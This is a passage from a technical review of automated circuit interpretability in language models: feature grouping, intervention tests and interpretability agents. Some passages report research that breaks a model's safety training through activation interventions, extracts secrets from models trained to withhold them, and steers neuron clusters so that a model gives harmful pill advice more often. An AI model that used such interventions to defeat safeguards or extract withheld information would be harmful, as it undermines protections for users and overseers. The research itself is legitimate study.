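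On inputs, the expert and the model were level on average, but the expert did better on all three "say" groups and the model did better on four of the other five. Knowing what drives a "say Austin" neuron requires some idea of how the network gets to Austin, and the words that drive it are less obvious than those that drive a "Dallas" neuron. On outputs, the model did better in seven comparisons and tied the eighth.

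The explainer model had two advantages over the expert. Its score is the best of 20 attempts on the same prompts, and another language model did the scoring. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the input scores substantially. With one expert and eight groups, the comparison suggests only that the explainer came close to expert level on groups that people had formed.

High scores also don't guarantee a readable description. One of the winning input descriptions in the full capitals run begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". The short names are easier to read but inconsistent. Arora and colleagues print two sets for the same numbered clusters, and one cluster is "Los Angeles California" in the first and "state tokens" in the second. Those names would lead a researcher to expect quite different effects from switching off the cluster.

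Patel and colleagues compared human and automatic groupings on 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. They had a language model write new descriptions for both, so the comparison doesn't cover the names that people chose. In feature detection, a judge reads a group's description and ten feature descriptions, then tries to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge tries to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's members.

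| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The pipeline's large lead in feature detection is probably misleading. The pipeline groups features by reading their descriptions, so the features in each group should have similar descriptions, whereas the human annotators could also use the graph.

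A further problem is that the wrong options come from features that a grouping left out. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the features they left out probably include many that would have fitted their groups, which makes the right answer harder to pick. The same effect may explain why the pipeline's score rises from about 82% when it sorts the top 200 features to 93% when it sorts all of them. Text detection avoids the first problem, and the groupings score about equally on it. The ordering was much the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges.

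The pipeline's groups are about as coherent as human ones, at a small fraction of the cost. But a coherent group can still be useless for explaining the behaviour, so tests on a circuit with a known structure are more informative.

### Finding the step through Texas

In the capitals task, researchers already know which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether their pipeline named a group after the intermediate state or country. It did for 97 prompts. In two of the other three graphs, relevant features were present but the pipeline hadn't grouped them, and the third had no such features. Suppressing the groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts that Gemma-2-2B initially got wrong.

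This is a strong result for such a simple method, but it involved some human work. A program searched the group names for the expected word, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. The grouping instructions also use examples such as "say California" and neighbouring states, so they may suit this task better than most. On a prompt whose mechanism is unknown, there is no expected word to search for.

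When Patel and colleagues gave the pipeline neurons instead of transcoder features, it placed only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of features. On a prompt about Burlington, it found no Vermont group among the neurons. They suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept, which conflicts with Cammarata's view of neurons. Another possible explanation is that they kept about 148 neurons per graph, compared with 45 features, to get a similar number of grouped components, and the extra neurons are more likely to be irrelevant to the prompt.

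Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's clusters by switching them off in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Two results fit the circuit especially well.

- Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Both are capitals or the start of one, so the model was still trying to name a capital but was less sure of the state.
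- Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the answer became "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. The model still had the state but no longer gave its capital.

Each ablation removed one part of the answer and left the other. But the "Dallas Texas" cluster combines two steps that people had drawn separately. Ablating it shows that the cluster carries information about the place, but doesn't show whether the model gets from Dallas to Texas before it gets to Austin.

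Attribution profiles may make this merger hard to avoid. The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so attribution has to trace a Texas neuron's activation largely to "Dallas", as it does for a Dallas neuron. If both neurons also promote "Austin", ADAG will score them as similar. A person, or GPT-5 mini in the Patel pipeline, can separate them by noticing that the Texas neuron also activates on text about Houston.

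For most clusters, the ablations are weak evidence of whether the name is right. Of the 25 clusters in the results for this prompt, 22 left "Austin" between 94% and 99% when switched off. Many had names about other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo", so switching them off should have little effect if the names are right. But if "Los Angeles California" is the right name for its cluster, switching that cluster off should noticeably lower "Sacramento" on the equivalent question about Los Angeles. "Sacramento" stayed at 89.1%, only about five percentage points lower than after most other ablations.

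Arora and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen3 32B, where it gave one cluster an overly narrow name, "Sacramento S-capitals". Switching that cluster off on the Dallas prompt cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, an effect that would be hard to predict from the name. In their text, they describe the cluster as a broad capitals group, which is a better name, but the automatic step didn't produce it.

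### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo used a harder test, in which a group has to produce a particular new answer. They took a prompt about one city, suppressed the groups for that city, its state or its capital, and amplified the matching groups from another prompt's graph. If the names are right, the model should give the capital of the second prompt's state.

Only the Dallas graph had a human annotation, so it was the only one where the automatic groups could be compared with human ones. With Dallas as the target and each of the 49 other states as the source, the pipeline's groups redirected Gemma-2-2B to "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups did so in 38. This difference is too small to matter, and the pipeline supplied the groups to suppress in both conditions. Random features from the same layers never redirected the model to "Austin", and features chosen by their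 influence in the graph did so at most 6 times.

The human annotation sorted 21 features into five groups, while the pipeline sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight. The automatic groups carry a larger share of the influence from prompt to answer, 0.53 against 0.30, but this is expected because they contain over 20 times as many features.

Across all pairs of states, swaps worked 72.8% of the time. The same rules worked for 77.8% of pairs when the task was to name the author of the book a character appears in, 41.7% for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% for the first name of a painter. Neither random nor high-influence features got above 8% on any of these tasks.

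The success rates are for the best setting found for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for an amplification strength that worked. They counted a swap as successful if the start of the right answer appeared anywhere in the continuation. When every pair of states used the same combination and strength, the best rate was 43.6%. The random features got fewer attempts, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one for states.

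It is not very surprising that amplifying "Say (Austin)" makes the model write "Austin", so swapping the intermediate step is more informative. For the book questions, changing only the book worked for 63.3% of pairs, while changing only the author worked for 10.0%. Features for *The Hunger Games* can therefore lead the model to the book's author, as the two-step account predicts.

A failed swap can show that a group of features was misnamed. Birardi and Paulo tried to turn a question about Windows into one about Oculus by swapping the "company" group. The model wrote "Rift", an Oculus headset, instead of the founder's name, and they concluded that the features represented the product rather than the company. A test on passages about Oculus could easily have missed this error, because the company and its product appear in the same texts.

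An earlier account of the method, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that it scored better on interpretability than geometric clustering did on two capitals circuits. The later paper doesn't compare the method with another grouping method. Nobody has run ADAG, the Patel pipeline and probe prompting on the same graphs with the same tests, so their results don't show how they rank.

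### Labels for addition

These methods suit simple facts because each step corresponds to something with a name, but addition is harder. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one that computes the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the sum. A useful grouping would distinguish something like these paths.

Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups. A language model then classified the names.

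| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

For example, the pipeline produced the group labels "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'" for the prompt "60 + 90 =". These labels reasonably summarize the texts that activate the features, but they do not explain how the model adds. The groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 graphs. A researcher who saw only those scores could not have known that the explanation was missing.

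ADAG produced more specific names for the same kind of task. Arora and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 two-digit additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got clusters with names such as "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". The first cluster is active mostly when the sum is around 40 or 140. An addition neuron may activate on dates, prices and page numbers in ordinary text, and you can see its role in arithmetic only by comparing its effects over many sums. The two experiments used different models, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

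More specific names can still be wrong. For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues switched off each cluster in the circuit and then doubled it. The top answer was always 42, which fits a model that adds using many overlapping rules of thumb, but the smaller changes are more informative. Switching off "correct even operand sums" raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 from almost zero to 2.8% and 1.5%, as expected from its name.

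Despite its name, the cluster "first operand echo" made the model less likely to repeat the first number in the sum, at least in this example. After most other ablations, the model assigned that number, 18, a probability of about 7%. Switching off the "echo" cluster raised this to 24.4%, and doubling the cluster lowered it to 0.3%. ADAG selects descriptions by how well they predict attribution profiles, and doesn't use the results of such interventions to choose or revise the names.

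### Settings chosen by hand

Arora and colleagues call ADAG fully automated, but they choose the number of clusters manually. They used 64 for capitals, 256 for addition, and 20 for a study of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice. With too few clusters, unrelated neurons share a name, and with too many, one function is split among several names. On a new task, someone has to choose the number of clusters without knowing how many functions there are.

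The other pipelines contain similar choices. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on a few trial circuits and then kept those thresholds constant, but didn't measure how much slightly different values would change the groups. Patel and colleagues chose a stricter limit for pruning graphs in the capitals prompts than in the comparison with human groupings.

Such choices don't count as human review, but they may not carry over to other tasks and models. Patel and colleagues tested one small model with one annotator model. Birardi and Paulo tested the same small model, and only on two-step facts. Most of the ADAG results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. The addition results suggest that the groups can become uninformative on a different kind of task without their scores dropping.

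### Answering a question from the graph

A researcher may not need every node grouped and named. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, presents a system of several language-model agents that answers questions asked in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow edges through the attribution graph and can call tools, including one that steers transcoder features. To handle a new kind of question, a user writes new instructions and supplies the tools, and no further training is needed.

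Tan and colleagues tested the system on finding spurious features in classifiers that read a model's activations, extracting a secret from models trained to withhold it, and breaking a model's safety training through interventions. It matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph. Researchers can check the outcomes of these tasks, which is an advantage over scoring a group's coherence. But where the system only matches a method that doesn't use the graph, the result gives little reason to think the graph was needed. A correct answer also doesn't confirm that the labels the agents read were accurate.

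## Testing a named circuit by intervention

A circuit with a name on every part makes four separate claims about the model. Each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The parts are necessary | Remove them; the behaviour should break down |
| The parts suffice | Keep them and patch everything else; the behaviour should survive |
| Nothing important is missing | Remove them; the rest of the model should retain no trace of the behaviour |
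| Each label is right | Change one part; the output should change in the way its label predicts |

A part can be sufficient without being necessary. If two attention heads can each copy "Mary" to the output, the model needs only one of them. A part can also be necessary without being sufficient. Leaving aside the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", the model needs both "Texas" and "say a capital" to reach the answer.

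### Testing the circuit as a whole

The first three claims are only about which parts belong to the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned them into statistical tests, three of which are strict.

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
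- **Independence.** After someone removes the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on the same prompts. If the two still rise and fall together, the circuit has left something out.
- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, cut one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. Many repetitions show how much a useless edge typically matters. Every edge in the real circuit should matter more than nearly all of these.

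Two circuits that programmers had built into artificial transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed the equivalence test, and only one, a small circuit that continues repeated sequences, passed the independence test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed every strict test. Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

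A circuit that fails a strict test can still be informative. The same two circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model, so they had clearly captured something about the model.

In the necessity tests, patching the entire model with activations from contrasting prompts did less damage than patching either circuit alone. This anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage that removing it causes.

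A circuit could pass all of these tests even if every part were mislabeled. Suppose a neuron labeled "Texas" has an activation near 5 on every prompt, and later layers adapted to that constant during training. Setting the neuron to zero could stop the model from answering "Austin" even if the neuron is unrelated to Texas. The ablation would show that the neuron affects the answer, which a careless reader would mistake for evidence that the label is correct.

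### Testing labels on a two-component circuit

A toy circuit that adds three numbers shows how to test a label separately. Component A reads the first two numbers and sends a result to component B, which adds the third and gives the answer. One researcher correctly labels A "sum of the first two numbers". Another has studied only inputs whose first two numbers are equal, such as (2, 2, 5), and labels it "twice the first number".

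An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached.

1. Run the circuit on a base input, (2, 2, 5). A sends 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 4, 0), and save what A sends, which is 5.
3. Use each label to predict the answer if A behaved as it did on the source input while B still saw the base input. The first label gives (1 + 4) + 5 = 10, and the second gives (2 × 1) + 5 = 7.
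4. Run the base input again with A's saved activation in place. The answer is 10, so the second label is wrong.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead makes every activation swap that should have no effect if the account of the circuit is right.

1. List the inputs that a label treats as equivalent. For "sum of the first two numbers", these are all inputs whose first two numbers add up to 4.
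2. Pick one at random, such as (1, 3, 9), and copy A's activation from it into the base run.
3. Treat B the same way. B should use only the third number from the prompt, so let it read the prompt from a random input that also ends in 5, such as (8, 0, 5), while A's result still reaches it.
4. Measure how much of the original behaviour survives all the swaps together. Here the answer stays at 9.

The table applies four interventions on A to both labels, always starting from (2, 2, 5).

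| Replacement for A's activation | "Sum of the first two" predicts | "Twice the first" predicts | Actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From (1, 4, 0) | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| From (1, 3, 9), the same sum | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| From (2, 7, 1), the same first number | 14 | 9 | 14 |

Ablation can't separate the labels because both predict the same loss.

However, scrubbing only penalises a label for leaving something out. If a third researcher claims that A passes on both numbers separately and that B adds all three, only inputs with the same first two numbers count as equivalent, and swapping between them changes nothing. This account also predicts every answer in the table correctly. To reject it, someone has to look inside A and notice that it sends the same thing for (2, 2) as for (1, 3).

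In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write that an interchange accuracy of 100% is uncommon in practice. They cite values of around 85% from their earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. Even 100% would support an account only for the interventions that researchers had run.

### Five labels and a medical question

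Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills. They set each of 20 clusters to zero in one test and doubled it in another, at every token position, and generated 50 answers per test. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the text was coherent.

Without steering, 28% of answers were harmful and 5% were incoherent. The table compares the five clusters that Arora and colleagues highlight with a plain reading of their labels.

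| Label | Prediction at zero | Harmful at zero | Prediction when doubled | Harmful when doubled | Incoherent, zero / doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | Rise | 88% | Fall | 20% | 21% / 7% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | None | 12% | None | 90% | 7% / 13% |
| Urgent medication reminders | Unclear | 0% | Unclear | 52% | 0% / 9% |
| Medication safety deflection | Rise | 0% | Fall | 38% | 0% / 16% |
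| Unsafe pill advice framing | Fall | 56% | Rise | 38% | 12% / 10% |

The results support the first label. Removing the cluster tripled the share of harmful answers. Some of those answers may have been incoherent, but subtracting the full 21% that were incoherent still leaves 67%. Doubling the cluster lowered the harmful share to 20%, but this is weak evidence because the drop amounts to only four answers out of 50.

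The "Ridiculous-to-introductory" cluster has one of the largest effects, though you wouldn't expect any from its name. It responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt. A researcher searching the labels for anything related to safety would have passed over it.

With the "medication safety deflection" neurons removed, none of the model's 50 answers were harmful. This is the reverse of what the name suggests, because removing neurons that steer the model towards safety should produce more harmful answers. The label could still be at least partly right, since several explanations of this result are compatible with it.

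One possible explanation is the wording of "safety deflection", which could mean deflecting a dangerous question or deflecting attention away from safety. The second reading fits the result. Broken output doesn't explain it, because the judge found no incoherent answers at zero.

The label may also describe a different effect from the one Arora and colleagues measured. ADAG traced the circuit from the last token before the answer begins, so its output descriptions concern the answer's first token. A cluster could promote a cautious opening word and still make harmful advice possible later in the answer by helping the model engage with the question.

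Finally, the answers may have been fluent but irrelevant. The coherence judge checked only whether the text read like a normal response. If removing the cluster stopped the model from recognising a question about pills, its answers could be both coherent and harmless. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar for "urgent medication reminders", which they think handles general instruction-following in this case. Reading a dozen of the answers would probably show whether they were irrelevant.

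Across about 150 variants of the prompt, the model gave fewer harmful answers when "medication safety deflection" contributed more (a correlation of −0.57). This correlation fits the name well and would have supported the wrong prediction, which only the intervention contradicts.

The results for all 20 clusters suggest more caution. Doubling a cluster raised the harmful share in 17 cases, to an average of 47%. Ten clusters raised it both when doubled and when set to zero. Disturbing the model may weaken its safety training in general, or the 28% baseline may be low by chance. Either way, a rise after doubling is poor evidence for a particular label. Steering random groups of neurons of the same size would show how large a rise to expect regardless of which neurons are chosen.

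Nine of the 20 labels refer to safety, caution or refusal without a "not" in front. Of the clusters with those labels, only "pills safety redirect" and "cautious medication hedging" moved in the predicted direction both times.

With 40 comparisons, some changes will look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous example of this problem. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

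A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, leaves five clear changes out of the 40.

- "Pills safety redirect" at zero fits its label.
- "Medication safety deflection" at zero goes against its label. So does "safety refusal trigger", which raised the harmful share to 66% when doubled.
- "Ridiculous-to-introductory" when doubled and "urgent medication reminders" at zero have labels that make no clear prediction.

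So ADAG found groups of neurons that strongly affect the behaviour, but their names were a poor guide to the direction of the effect.

### Backup components

Ablation could also lead an automated system to reject a correct label. If a model has backups for its "Texas" features, as GPT-2 small has for its name-copying heads, switching those features off may have little effect on the model's answer, "Austin".

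One remedy is to hold the later components at their normal values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did. This shows what the part contributes in a normal run, which is what a circuit's label usually describes. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs the result of an ordinary ablation, which shows what the model would do without the part.

Another remedy is to remove several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets, so researchers have to choose which to test. None of these combinations will include a backup outside the circuit.

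### Activations that never occur naturally

Interventions often put a model into a state that no real input produces. If a neuron's activation never drops below 3 on ordinary text, setting it to zero takes it outside its normal range, and doubling it can also push it far outside that range. The resulting change in the model's behavior may then be weak evidence of what the neuron normally does.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a subtler version of this problem. Because features are usually directions, researchers often patch an activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the activations from runs A and B, patching from A into B gives

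patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) v.

One example of the danger is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units, whose values are always (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect it if it were not always zero.

Suppose a researcher now runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The first unit's value differs between the runs, and the patch splits that difference evenly between the two units. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, although the third unit actually carries it and is not part of the direction.

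The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used training to find a direction in one MLP layer that would change the model's answer on the IOI task. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Logit difference removed |
| --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
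| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The residual direction, without the part that can't affect the next outputs | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer. Most of this effect disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. That part can't affect the output by itself, so the patch must have been moving a difference from it into a part that can. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its effect, and other experiments confirmed that the model uses it to track which name came first.

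Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They show that the same check would also label the third hidden unit in the toy network an illusion, though everyone agrees that this unit is causally responsible for the output. When the supposedly irrelevant part is removed, patching 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 1.8. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the log-odds halfway is still substantial, because three such components together would change the answer.

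The objection to the toy example is sound, and Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction between its three units as artificial, since a different choice of axes would swap their roles. In a real transformer, however, that change of axes would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Neither group disputes that patching a direction can control an output without showing how the model normally produces it. A circuit's label is a claim about how the model normally works, so controlling the output isn't enough to validate the label.

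A program can check for this by patching the whole component as well as the direction. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the component that contains it, the label needs further tests. The direction could still be real if another direction in the same layer normally cancels it out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel this neatly.

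### Averages that hide opposite effects

Most scores in this field are averages over prompts, so an intervention that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half will appear to do nothing. ADAG's capitals results include a case close to this. Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster labeled "state name bias" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three questions. Here the "typical" effect for a question is the median over all the clusters they switched off for that question.

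| Right answer | Its probability: typical / this cluster off | State name | Its probability: typical / this cluster off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 96.5% / 94.1% | Texas | 1.6% / 0.5% |
| Sacramento | 93.6% / 74.2% | California | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Atlanta | 31.0% / 43.6% | Georgia | 65.2% / 34.0% |

The model got much worse on one question and much better on another, so the right answer became only about three percentage points less likely on average.

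Testing the label also requires measuring how likely the state names are, rather than the right answer. If the cluster biases the model towards state names, turning it off should make those names less likely. The last column shows this for Texas and Georgia, but not for California. On the third question, the model usually answers with the state instead of its capital, so weakening the bias helps it answer correctly. A program that records only accuracy would miss the pattern that supports the label.

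### Different circuits that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass every test. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first listed every possible circuit in this network, which has six hidden neurons, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to describe its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8. That gives more than 45,000 complete explanations of the network.

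Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 such placements with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so interchange interventions didn't show which algorithm the network used.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer competing interpretations than these networks do, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check.

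Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants an explanation only to predict and control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do both. I think this is mostly right for automatic labelling, provided the tests cover the cases in which people will use the label. In the addition example, the labels "A adds the first two numbers" and "A passes both on" give the same predictions for every swap of A's whole activation, but their predictions could differ when someone changes only part of it.

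A system that stops at the first explanation to pass its tests may therefore have found only one of many that would pass. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. It would be more useful to run the search several times and, where the explanations differ, look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

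### What can run unattended

Much of this work can be automated once someone has chosen the prompts and the metric. A program can remove a circuit, keep only the circuit, or compare it with random circuits. It can check whether a steered activation stays within its normal range, hold later components fixed, report the effect on each prompt, and correct for the number of tests. It can also repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such controls, along with milder ones like randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. HYVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, already runs ablations, patches and interchange interventions and gives its own verdict on each hypothesis.

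Several steps still depend on judgements that the program can't make from the numbers. Someone has to turn a label into a prediction, which is easy for "sum of the first two numbers" and hard for "ridiculous-to-introductory". For causal scrubbing, someone also has to decide which inputs count as equivalent. If the label is "Texas", a prompt about Houston can clearly replace one about Dallas, but a prompt about Texas toast may not qualify.

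The hardest judgement is what counts as the same behaviour. When Arora and colleagues switched off the "Dallas Texas" cluster, the model put more probability on "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". The intervention damaged the model's ability to name the right capital but largely preserved its ability to name some capital, so the cluster's label depends on which of these is treated as the behaviour.

A language model can judge whether an answer is harmful, but the result depends on the model and its instructions. According to Arora and colleagues, the researchers who discovered the medical prompt reported harmful answers 5.5% of the time. Arora and colleagues got 28% for the same prompt with a different judge and different instructions. Other differences in set-up may explain part of this gap, but the gap is larger than many of the changes that steering produced.

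## Agents that propose and test their own explanations

Interpretability agents decide for themselves which experiment would show that a label is wrong. A fixed pipeline can run an ablation, but a person has to decide which experiment to run.

MAIA, the multimodal automated interpretability agent that Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in 2024, is the forerunner of these agents. It studies image models, mostly one neuron at a time. A vision-language model writes short programs that call tools, including some that find the images that most activate a neuron and others that generate or edit images. If a neuron fires on pictures of dogs on grass, for example, the agent can generate an image of a dog on sand and check whether the neuron still fires. InterpAgent applies a similar idea to features in language models. Both agents describe components in isolation, whereas HYVE, the agent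 from Khan and colleagues, explains the components of a circuit and tests each explanation by intervening on the component.

### The loop in HYVE

HYVE starts from a circuit that someone has already located. It receives a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task, and works through the circuit's components one at a time.

1. **Observe.** HYVE plans a measurement, writes Python code for it, runs the code on the model and summarises the result. Interventions aren't allowed yet.
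2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes what the component computes, which tokens or positions it reads, and what it contributes to later components.
3. **Intervene.** It writes down its prediction, then runs an ablation or a patching experiment.
4. **Decide.** It answers "support" or "refute", with instructions to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation it returns to step 2, taking along the failed hypothesis and the reason it failed.

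HYVE can try up to three hypotheses per component, and gets five attempts at running code each time it observes or intervenes. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and moves on. At the end, it gives every component one of five role tags and a one-sentence description, and describes the task the whole circuit performs. It doesn't see the list of tags until then, so the list can't influence its hypotheses.

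### Circuits whose true roles are known

Khan and colleagues evaluated HYVE on models built from programs because nobody knows the true circuits of a model trained on ordinary text.

The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can compute. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, so every variable in the program has a known place in the network. However, the compiled weights look very different from those that training produces.

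InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, makes the models more realistic by training a new transformer to imitate the compiled one. Training adjusts the weights so that interchange interventions change the output as they would in the compiled model, and penalises any effect from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations are much closer to those of an ordinary transformer, but each computation still happens in its assigned component.

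Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of these models. They traced 163 components to the program variables they implement and wrote a tag and a description for each by hand. They left out InterpBench's two IOI models because an agent's training data could include descriptions of that circuit. The circuits are small, with an average of 1.94 components and a maximum of ten.

| Tag | Type of component | Job | Number |
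| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapper | MLP layer | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | Detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises many positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

### The running fraction of "x"

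In one of the tasks, the model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the right outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two components. The MLP in layer 0 marks each letter as "x" or not, and an attention head in layer 1 averages the marks over all positions so far.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HYVE first compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of each other. HYVE hypothesised that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by replacing the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, then doing the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the model behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed. HYVE correctly tagged the MLP as an indicator.

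The attention head is harder. Khan and colleagues print a only partly correct description of it, in which the head attends mainly to positions with an "x" and computes the running fraction. The head does compute the fraction, but it must attend equally to every position so far because the fraction is a plain average. After c, x, a, the marks are 0, 1 and 0, and equal attention gives 1/3. Any preference for "x" would raise that figure, and attending only to "x" would give 1.

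The planned test could not have caught the error. It replaced the head's contribution with an average and measured whether the damage varied with the fraction. Any head that carries the fraction would pass this test, regardless of how it calculated the fraction. Printing the attention weights, which takes one line of code, would have exposed the error.

### Results by model

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. The last row of the table comes from human ratings of only 17 components per model.

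| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components with the right tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

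The tag scores are inflated because HYVE can tell from a component's name whether it is an MLP layer or an attention head, and each tag occurs with only one of the two. A program that answered "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would score 64% ((72 + 32)/163) without running anything. Claude scored 15 percentage points higher than that, and Qwen scored three points higher.

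The task scores also overstate how well HYVE understands the mechanism, because it can often guess the task from the examples. Its instructions tell it to go with the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. An agent could therefore describe the running-fraction task perfectly even after misunderstanding both components.

That leaves the component descriptions as the best measure of whether an agent can name the parts of a circuit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two scores counted. Two people rated a sample by the same rules, and their lower scores agreed well with those of the two models (Cohen's κ was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The best average score was 0.59, which is modest for circuits that mostly have one or two components and is unlikely to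 be due to inconsistent judging.

The work also costs more than labelling single features. The full benchmark cost $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or between 21 and 91 cents per component. InterpAgent, which used a much cheaper model, cost about 0.6 cents per feature.

### Where the loop breaks down

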